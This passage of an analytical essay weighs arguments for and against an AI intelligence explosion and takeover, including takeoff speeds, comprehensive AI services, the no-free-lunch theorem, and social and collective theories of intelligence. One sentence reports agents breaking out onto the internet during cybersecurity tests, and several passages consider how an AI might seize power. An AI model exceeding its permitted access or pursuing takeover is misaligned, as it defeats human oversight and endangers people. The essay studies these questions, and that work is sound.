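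Hanson made the same point in a 2010 parody about a "city-ularity", in which somebody discovers a deep theory of cities, builds the perfect one, earns trillions from selling the land and spends the money on a war machine. In his view, cities work because people have got countless interdependent details right, and nobody understands those details well enough to design a vastly better city all at once. He thinks the same is true of minds.

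Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists *The Betterness Explosion*, from June 2011, among Hanson's main pieces on AI. In the piece, someone discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also better at improving the theory. After a few rounds, this person is so much better at business, elections and weapons that they could rule the world, so it becomes terribly important that they be nice. The story is silly because "better" describes many unrelated things, and there is no reason to expect one theory to improve them all. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is a similar word and means little more than "mentally better".

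The parody shows that having one word for something doesn't mean there is one thing to improve, but it doesn't show that intelligence is like betterness. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is less like a city than like a car, a machine with inputs and outputs that engineers can work on. The current argument also relies on more specific quantities that have improved, such as the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The parody is a stronger objection to the claim that an AI that is superb at AI research will therefore be superb at politics and war.

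### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives a simpler reason to expect gradual change. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. People will already be using the slightly worse version, making money from it and investing in the next one. The same applies to self-improvement, so there should be AI that is mediocre at improving AI before there is AI that is great at it. When an extremely powerful system arrives, it will have to compete with many systems that are nearly as good.

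Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. In it, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years.

The usual counterexample to gradual improvement is human evolution, which seems to have turned a fairly unimpressive ape into a species that dominates the planet. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so there were still easy gains available when that ability began to matter. AI developers have been trying to make useful systems all along, so they are less likely to have missed such large gains.

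Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy suggests another reply, that a small, smooth change can have an abrupt effect. A chain reaction just below the threshold dies out instead of producing a slightly smaller explosion. Yudkowsky similarly expected self-improving AI to either stall or take off, because steady growth would require just the right amount of diminishing returns.

Experience since 2018 mostly supports Christiano's view. AI models took over more and more of the programming at AI companies, and investors funded better models, without a sudden leap between versions. However, people were still doing essential parts of the research, so progress could still jump once AI can do the research without them. Gradual progress can also be fast or dangerous, and Christiano now thinks an early AI takeover is possible.

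### Services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could rapidly improve AI without any single system improving itself. A company could automate AI research one task at a time. One system might propose designs for new models, another write the code and a third test the results. Each would have a limited job and would need no goals beyond it. Together they could develop new AI services for almost any purpose, including better ones for AI research. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

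On this view, general intelligence belongs to a whole collection of AI systems, just as a modern economy can make almost anything but no single factory can. A takeover would require many of these systems to work together towards a long-term goal that nobody needed to give them. This is a good answer to the claim that superhuman research ability must take the form of a single agent with its own plans.

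The main reply is that agents will be more useful. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people will prefer systems that can act over systems that only give advice. A system that chooses its own experiments and data should also learn faster than one that waits for instructions. A single general system might find connections that a collection of specialists would miss.

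AI companies have since moved towards general-purpose models that act as agents, as Branwen expected. They also run these models as many separate copies with limited jobs, which is closer to Drexler's picture. But an agent with a limited job can still act outside it, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke out onto the internet during their cybersecurity tests.

### Could intelligence keep growing that fast?

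The philosopher David Thorstad accepts several claims that other critics dispute, including that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He objects to how fast AI would have to improve, and for how long. In one of Bostrom's models, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

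Thorstad first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, since fast growth often slows down. In 1960 researchers published a model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept following the same curve, but population growth slowed instead. Critics commenting on Riley Harris's summary of the paper pointed out that economic growth has become faster over history, so further acceleration might not be extraordinary. A defender answered that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential, which means a constant percentage rate. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is reasonable for growth towards infinity, but it has much less force against a claim that AI could make five years of progress in one, because that needs only a short burst of acceleration.

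Another objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI research to follow the same pattern, whoever does it, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

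That is probably right, but it doesn't settle whether progress will speed up. If chip capacity doubled every two years over that period, an 18-fold fall in productivity means each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated. That didn't happen with chips, whose researchers were human, but better AI might multiply the number of artificial researchers in this way. The defender in the comments agreed that diminishing returns aren't decisive by themselves, and said the paper treats them as one reason to ask for stronger arguments.

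Thorstad's third objection is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research involves programming, experiments, chip production and much else, so one slow part could hold everything up. Commenters replied that researchers can often work around a shortage. If they lack data, for example, they can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that need less data. The objection still stands because nobody has shown that every important shortage has a way around it. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year.

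Physical limits are a related problem. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the circuits can overheat. Improvement has to slow eventually, but Thorstad doesn't show that the slowdown will come near the human level. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics allows human intelligence to run on very little power.

Finally, Thorstad argues that large increases in computing power have produced modest increases in ability. A good circuit had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power led to only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

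Whether improvement looks steady or exponential depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic: each additional 400-point lead over an opponent multiplies the expected odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. There may be no correct answer to whether a chess program has become twice as good or a thousand times as good. That weakens Thorstad's objection, but it is also a problem for the claim that intelligence will double every few months.

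One way to avoid the problem is to ask how much research AI systems can do instead of how intelligent they are. When Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson shared their 2025 reply, *Rebooting the singularity*, online, a reader objected that running two copies of an AI isn't like hiring two researchers with different backgrounds. One of the two authors answered with an imaginary machine that copies Ava, a talented researcher. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and work on different problems, while a company hiring thousands of other people would have to settle for less talented ones. The reader agreed that a few copies of Ava would help a lot, but thought a whole company of them would become a "groupthink factory".

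### What is left of the argument for an explosion

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offered. Chalmers supported the idea that design ability keeps pace with intelligence by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He said that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing important. This is a single example from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

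The effort behind chip progress had grown enormously, but Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion assumed that design effort had stayed roughly constant while computer systems doubled in capacity every 18 months. Constant effort would have meant that improvements were getting easier to make. Once the model accounts for the growth in effort, it no longer predicts even exponential growth in intelligence.

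Showing that the old arguments were weak doesn't show that their conclusion was wrong, and better evidence has appeared since. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety, but they also support the strong version with evidence and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* is more moderate, rating the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. The mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, suggests that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

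The takeover argument is weaker if the intelligence explosion is less extreme. Thorstad points out that slower progress gives rivals more time to compete and everyone else more time to react, which makes it harder to explain how one AI would end up in charge. A less extreme explosion could still be very dangerous, for example by helping someone build new weapons, even if no single AI took over.

### Fast progress and slow effects

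Change could also be gradual even if AI improves very quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They argue that the effects of AI depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, a hospital that gets a brilliant diagnostic system still has to test it, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

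They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If the gap persists, AI could advance quickly in mathematics and programming but still have much more difficulty running a company or a government. They want governments and other institutions to reform now, and they call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defense against AI risks.

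This is a good reason to expect AI to spread through the economy more slowly than its test scores rise. It is a weaker reason to expect the improvement loop inside an AI company to be slow, because the company can start using a better model the day it is ready. It is also a weaker reason to expect a slow takeover, because an AI that steals money or breaks into computers doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. So the more an AI would need people's cooperation to gain power, the more protection slow institutions provide.

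## The case that intelligence is not a single quantity

Hanson's joke about betterness rests on a suspicion that "intelligence" is one word for many loosely related things. Other critics have made that case directly. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock traces the problem to the psychologist Edwin Boring, who explained the new intelligence tests in 1923 by defining intelligence as whatever the tests test.

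Some critics who share this complaint think nobody can put minds in order, while others think that no mind is truly general.

### No ladder to climb

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objects to Bostrom and others drawing intelligence as a line that runs from a small animal up to a genius and then on to AI. If there were such a line, somebody should be able to put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla in order on it. Biologists can measure many particular kinds of animal thinking, but they have no single measure that does this. According to Kelly, a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Calculators and search engines also beat people at some mental tasks and can't attempt most others.

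This seems accurate as a description of animals and machines. But it doesn't support Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because a mind could have a hundred separate abilities and be better than people at all of them.

Kelly argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing especially well, like a Swiss army knife. After 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. Kelly's view was a reasonable guess about AI in 2017, when the best systems mostly did one job each. Since then, companies have used the same general-purpose models for programming, mathematics and much else, so the trade-off is at least less severe than he expected.

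Kelly also thinks that every dimension of intelligence has a limit, since temperature, speed and other physical quantities do, and asks why the limit couldn't be at or just above the human level. We know that it is much higher for some abilities. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the AI safety research institute MIRI, Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and was far better than any human after three days. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so we can't infer from this where the limit is for politics or science, but it does show that human experts can be far from the limit without knowing it.

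Kelly expects AI to produce a great variety of strange minds that are "extra-human" rather than superhuman. He doubts that any of them could solve problems such as ageing just by thinking, because biologists need experiments on living cells, which take months or years. Waiting for these experiments would slow an AI's progress in medicine whether or not intelligence is a single quantity.

### When a ranking depends on the weights

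An example with invented scores shows the problem with having no single scale for intelligence. Suppose researchers test two AI systems on mathematics, persuasion and planning.

| System | Mathematics | Persuasion | Planning | Average with equal weights | Average if mathematics counts for 60% and the others for 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 60 | 67 | 64 |

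B is ahead if all three abilities count equally, but A is ahead if mathematics counts for 60%. If the other two abilities share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when mathematics counts for about 45%. Which system is more intelligent therefore depends on the weights, and the right weights depend on what the system is for. A company that wants to automate its research might prefer A, while a political party would probably prefer B.

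Equal weights aren't a neutral choice, because there is no natural way to decide how many points of persuasion a point of mathematics is worth. Suppose the researchers mark mathematics out of 200 instead of 100, so that A scores 180 and B scores 120. With equal weights, A now averages 90 and B about 87, which puts A ahead.

A third system, C, scores 95 in mathematics, 85 in persuasion and 70 in planning. C beats both A and B on every ability, so it ranks first whatever positive weights the researchers choose. It also ranks first if they rescale any of the tests, as long as higher scores still mean better performance. Here "C is more intelligent than A" has a clear meaning, even though intelligence is not one thing. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than the blogger's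 grandmother because he would beat her at free weights, weight machines and other tests, and saying so doesn't require believing in a pure essence of strength.

C scores higher than A on everything, so it ranks above A however the scores are weighted, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. C leads by about 23 points with equal weights and by 16 when mathematics counts for 60%.

As the number of abilities grows, it also becomes less likely that one system will beat another on all of them. Suppose two systems are equally likely to be ahead on each ability, and the result on each is independent of the others. The chance that one of them leads on every ability is then 1 in 4 for three abilities and 1 in 512 for ten. If Kelly is right that minds have a great many dimensions, one mind should rarely lead another on all of them, unless abilities tend to rise together.

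### What psychologists found in people

People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this early in the twentieth century and suggested that a single general factor, which psychologists call *g*, contributed to performance on all the tests.

Psychologists find *g* with a method called factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between tests. A correlation of 0 means that scores on two tests have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. Suppose that the correlation is 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 between vocabulary and puzzles, and 0.42 between arithmetic and puzzles. A psychologist then looks for one hidden variable that could account for all three figures. In the simplest version, each test has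 a "loading", which is its correlation with the hidden variable, and multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation between them. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles fit exactly:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and puzzles: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- arithmetic and puzzles: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in people's scores that is associated with the factor. In this example, that share is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for puzzles, and the rest comes from more specific abilities and from chance. Real studies use many more tests, and the fit is only approximate. The leading theories put a layer of broad abilities between *g* and the individual tests.

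Factor analysis would give the same result whatever caused the correlations, so it can't show that *g* is a thing in the brain. A mind could have 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, with each test drawing equally on a random 500 of them. Any two tests would then share about 250 abilities, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. A factor analysis of many such tests would find a strong general factor, with loadings of about 0.7, even though the mind had no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made an argument of this kind in 1916.

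*g* is still useful. Intelligence tests give some of the most repeatable results in psychology and help predict how people will do at school. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet compares *g* to physical fitness. If you tested people on sprinting, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, the results would probably correlate, and a single fitness score would summarize them fairly well. But a very fit person couldn't survive on Venus, and the score wouldn't help much in comparing a person with a motorcycle, which would easily win the sprint but couldn't do sit-ups.

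Applying *g* to AI raises a similar problem. Psychologists calculate *g* from differences in how people perform on tasks that people can do, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it superbly must have been good at learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without any such general ability, and its methods were of little use for anything except similar board games.

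IQ scores are also limited because they describe a person's position among other people. The average is 100, and on most modern tests every 15 points is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores followed a bell curve exactly, the highest among eight billion people would be around 195. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a post in which Chollet mocks the idea that a future AI will have "10,000 IQ". That score would be 660 standard deviations above the average and would be meaningless on any test.

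### Intelligence as the ability to learn

In his 2019 paper, Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills, over some range of tasks. This differs from measuring skill itself. Suppose two systems with the same built-in knowledge meet an unfamiliar game. One plays it well after 50 games and the other needs 5,000. By this definition the faster learner is more intelligent, even if the slower one plays a million games and eventually beats it every time.

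Skill alone is a misleading measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into a program, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying a practically unlimited amount of practice. OpenAI trained a system called Five on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But it could play only a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

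To separate learning from skill, Chollet imagines a system that practises a task and then produces a "skill program", a frozen copy of everything it has learned about that task. The skill program then handles new situations without further learning. The score has to account for how much built-in knowledge and practice went into the program, and how different the new situations were from the practice ones.

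This still measures intelligence with a number, and Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to measure people and machines on the same basis. But Chollet rejects a number that doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. The value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective" in Chollet's view, so choosing tasks raises the same problem as choosing weights.

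Defining intelligence as efficient learning also leaves out a lot of what people mean by the word. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence (2024)* doubts that the everyday idea reduces to efficient learning. This matters for a takeover because an AI that is extremely good at breaking into computers is dangerous even if it needed an enormous amount of training.

In the post that Towell quotes, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compares making a system more intelligent to making a ball rounder, since there is little left to gain once the ball is nearly round. He is probably right that a bound exists, because no learner can get more information out of an example than the example contains. But according to the 2019 paper, there is no reason to assume that people are already at the bound. Even a learner at the bound could become more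 powerful by thinking faster, remembering more or running as a million copies.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet had taken a harder line two years earlier in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky quotes passage by passage in his reply. Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that "we know this for a fact" from a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem.

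David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorem in 1997. It states that any two search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems of a given size, if every problem counts equally and neither method checks the same option twice. A method that beats random guessing on some problems must therefore do worse than random guessing on others.

Predicting coin flips is a simple example. There are eight possible sequences of three flips. If the first two flips are heads, the third can be heads or tails, so either prediction is right in one of the two remaining sequences and wrong in the other. The same is true after any other first two flips, so no rule for predicting the third flip can be right more than half the time, averaged over all eight sequences.

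The theorem is correct, but it depends on counting every sequence equally, and most possible sequences have no pattern. Under that assumption, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is no more likely than before to land heads again. In the real world, you would be foolish to bet against heads after such a run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

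Yudkowsky's reply shows how one method can be more general than another in a world with patterns. The simplest method in the reply always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and terrible for most other coins. A more general method is Laplace's rule of succession, which learns from the flips so far:

chance of heads on the next flip = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (total flips so far + 2)

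Before the first flip, Laplace's rule gives heads a 50% chance. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two-thirds. On a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, it does almost as well as the fixed 73% rule within a couple of hundred flips, and it can also handle a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But Laplace's rule can't learn the order of the flips. If a coin keeps repeating heads-tails-tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon notices the pattern and predicts every flip. So the person is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed rule, and this ranking doesn't require any of them to be good at every imaginable problem.

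Chollet accepts in his 2019 paper that the problems we meet in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. This weakens the argument, but every learner still has to make assumptions, and human assumptions fit some problems much better than others. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. People can also solve shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and are almost helpless in four.

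This is good evidence that human intelligence suits some problems better than others, but weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because an AI doesn't have to share our weaknesses and could write itself a program for problems that don't suit it. The 2017 essay said a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky answered that people with suitable controls could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot, much as they learned to fly planes.

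### Are people general?

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly in December 2025 about whether human intelligence is general. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, an AI pioneer, says that people only seem general to themselves. His favorite example is chess, which people play badly by a computer's standards because they can't remember and search enough positions. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but argued that with enough time, memory and data, a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute. To him, the impressive thing about chess is that a species that evolved to hunt and gather invented it at all.

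Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The number of possible problems is enormous. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2 to the power of 1,024 different rules for turning them into a yes or a no, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But almost all of those rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis's unlimited memory and LeCun's space of all possible problems are both far from anything a real mind has to deal with.

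Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists outperform generalists. A system with limited resources will do better at one task if it doesn't also have to use them on unrelated tasks, and training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at each. Their example is AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins, which did far better than earlier methods. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry could match a specialist at either job, unless it had specialists inside it. That exception is large, because some AI models already send different inputs to different parts of the network, which Goldfeder and colleagues count as specialization. If a single system can contain as many specialists as it needs, the advantages of specialization don't prevent it from being good at everything.

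They want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of general intelligence. This means AI that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. But AI research, persuasion and breaking into computers are all tasks that people can do, so Bostrom would be just as worried about a superhuman adaptable intelligence that could quickly learn to beat everyone at all three.

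## The case that advanced intelligence has to be social

IQ tests and chess ratings measure what one mind can do by itself. Some critics of the takeover argument think it is a mistake to look for intelligence in a single mind, because people get most of their abilities from other people and use those abilities together.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which also appeared in *Science*, is the most direct recent version of this view. James Evans is a sociologist, Benjamin Bratton is a philosopher of technology and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is an AI researcher, and all three belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team. They reject the picture of one enormous mind that improves itself until it is godlike. They still expect an intelligence explosion, and they think one has in a sense already begun. But they expect it to involve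 eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and they compare its growth to that of a city.

People who call intelligence social can mean at least four different things:

- Intelligence arises through society. A mind becomes capable by learning from other minds.
- Intelligence consists in social relations. It belongs to the group and not to any member.
- Intelligence works better in groups. Several minds that argue and share information outperform one.
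- Intelligence needs society in order to act. Even a brilliant mind can do little without other people's work and cooperation.

Someone can learn from others and benefit from their help without needing them for every task. A mathematician stranded on a desert island can still prove theorems, even though the skills came from teachers and books, and colleagues would probably improve the work. But the mathematician probably couldn't build a computer there alone.

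The difference matters for the takeover argument. If intelligence only arises through society, an AI could learn from people and then do without them. If it only works better in groups, a company could run its AI as a group of agents. A single AI would have much more trouble if intelligence existed only between minds, or if the AI could do nothing without human help. Evans and colleagues make all four claims, but their evidence is much better for some than for others.

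### How people came to depend on each other's knowledge

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let people pass on what they knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member lived. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

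The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the build-up of knowledge across generations the "cultural ratchet", after a tool that turns in only one direction. Each generation starts with the previous one's inventions and improves some of them, so nobody has to rediscover everything. *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, notes that new technologies often come from many people's small improvements over time.

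Knowledge is lost between generations if people copy it badly. Suppose building a boat takes 20 steps, and an apprentice has a 95% chance of learning each step correctly. Only about 36% of apprentices will learn the whole method. If the chance rises to 99% per step, about 82% will. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports a computer simulation of populations whose members could learn alone or from each other. When most members began as social learners, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy passed 85%. When most began by learning alone, which is more realistic, the threshold was nearly 100%. The simulation's design may exaggerate the threshold, but the result helps explain why cumulative culture is so rare among animals.

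Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, go further and describe a society as a "collective brain". According to *Animal and human innovation*, they argue that inventions don't depend on unusually inventive individuals, or even on anyone understanding why the inventions work. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares inventors to neurons, because a society doesn't need any particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't need any particular neuron. On this view, innovation depends on how many people exchange ideas, how accurately they copy them and how much the ideas vary.

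In a 2019 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of people to move weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Each person saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the later participants understood the physics no better than the first ones.

Some historical evidence also links larger populations to a wider variety of tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) counted the kinds of fishing tools in ten traditional Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The pattern is far from perfect, since the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and only 19 kinds. Ten societies are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as richer fishing grounds that supported more people and made more tools worthwhile.

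All this makes a strong case that human intelligence arises through society, but it doesn't show that brains were unimportant. Brains and societies probably improved together. The usual evidence that primate intelligence grew with group size is that species in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of it. So larger groups came with better individual brains. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and also found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

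Language models fit the cultural account well, because they learn from a huge record of what people have written to each other. Evans and colleagues call this the cultural ratchet made "computationally active". But once a model has learned from that record, it doesn't need to keep consulting the people who wrote it. Learning from people isn't always necessary either, since AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without seeing any human games.

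The collective-brain theory may even help the case for an intelligence explosion. If innovation depends on a large population that shares ideas and copies them accurately, a company running millions of AI researchers has much of what innovation requires. The researchers could exchange results within seconds, and copying a trained model loses nothing, whereas a human apprentice always misses something. But the company would lack diversity, as Salvaggio argued. The theory therefore gives a reason to doubt that a million identical AIs would achieve as much as a million scientists, though it doesn't imply that they would achieve only as much as one.

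### Does intelligence belong to individuals?

Evans and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that intelligence is by nature "relational" and that human intelligence is already a property of groups. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, examine the opposite assumption in definitions of artificial general intelligence. They separate two kinds of individualism. The first treats intelligence as a property of a single person or machine, and the second measures it by testing each person or machine alone. Most AI tests do both, by giving one model a set of tasks with nobody else involved.

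Bostrom doesn't fit this description, even though critics often treat him as the main defender of the lone superintelligence. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, he counts companies, academic communities and even gossip networks as ways of increasing intelligence, and he compares machines with humanity's combined ability as well as with individual people. Good's definition is more individualistic, since a machine could meet it by surpassing every person individually and still be weaker than several billion people working together. To take over, the machine would have to beat the people who organised against it, not just the best individuals one at a time.

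*Unsocial Intelligence* argues that the choice between defining intelligence as something individuals have and something groups have depends on values, because it affects what researchers build. A company that wants to match an isolated person will build something different from one that wants to help a community solve problems. The paper doesn't try to prove that intelligence really belongs to groups. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what AI designed to help a community would look like, and that humanity's collective intelligence may be impossible to measure.

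The example of the Sumerian scribe shows that an organisation can do things no member understands, but not that its members lack intelligence of their own. A scribe can still do arithmetic after leaving the granary, unlike a neuron removed from a brain. The comparison between inventors and neurons has the same flaw.

One reply is that people who think alone are still having a conversation, but with imagined critics. The philosopher George Herbert Mead and the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin both described thought in roughly this way, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple agents. This reply preserves the idea that intelligence is relational, but if the relations can all be inside one head, they can presumably all be inside one machine too.

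### Do groups reason better than individuals?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. This would explain why people readily accept weak reasons for their own opinions but quickly see what is wrong with someone else's. On this view, people who reason alone tend to make mistakes, while a group can do well because its members correct each other.

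A logic puzzle called the Wason selection task provides some of the best evidence. Suppose four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back? Most people choose E and 4, or just E. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

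David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to students in 1998. Only 9% of those working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If groups had succeeded only when at least one member could have solved it alone, about 40% would have got it right, so the discussion seems to have helped. But the task has one right answer, which is easy to defend once someone has found it. Groups may do less well when nobody can prove who is right, as is usual in politics and business strategy.

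Mercier and Sperber's theory mainly supports the claim that intelligence works better in groups. It also covers how human reasoning arose, but a machine didn't evolve among people it had to persuade, so it might have different weaknesses.

Psychologists have also looked for a group version of *g*. Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in 2010 that some groups did better than others across a wide range of tasks. They gave 192 small groups tasks such as brainstorming and planning, then used factor analysis to look for a common factor behind the scores. The main factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance, according to a later paper, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* The equivalent figure for individuals is usually 30% to 50%.

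Woolley's team called this factor "collective intelligence", or *c*. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that groups did better when members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading other people's emotions. Members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with *c* (0.15). In one study, *c* correlated at 0.52 with how well groups later played checkers against a computer, and in the other, at 0.28 with how they did on an architectural design task. One problem with the test of reading emotions is that many people score close to the maximum.

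Attempts to replicate the factor, *c*, have had inconsistent results. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found 19 separate samples containing 1,359 groups. Every attempt by Woolley or her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers partly or completely failed. Only seven of the samples came from independent researchers. In one of those, a study of 86 online groups, *c* had almost no relationship with performance on a later task.

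Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that groups that scored well on one task tended to score well on others. But *High-performing teams* quotes their conclusion that the members' average IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. If so, *c* may measure little more than the members' individual intelligence.

Rowe and colleagues combined the results on later tasks and found an average correlation of 0.26 with *c*, so *c* accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. The correlation with members' average IQ was only 0.06, but that figure came from five samples, and three earlier reviews of group performance had found a correlation of 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. The evidence is too weak to conclude either that *c* doesn't exist or that it matters more than having intelligent members.

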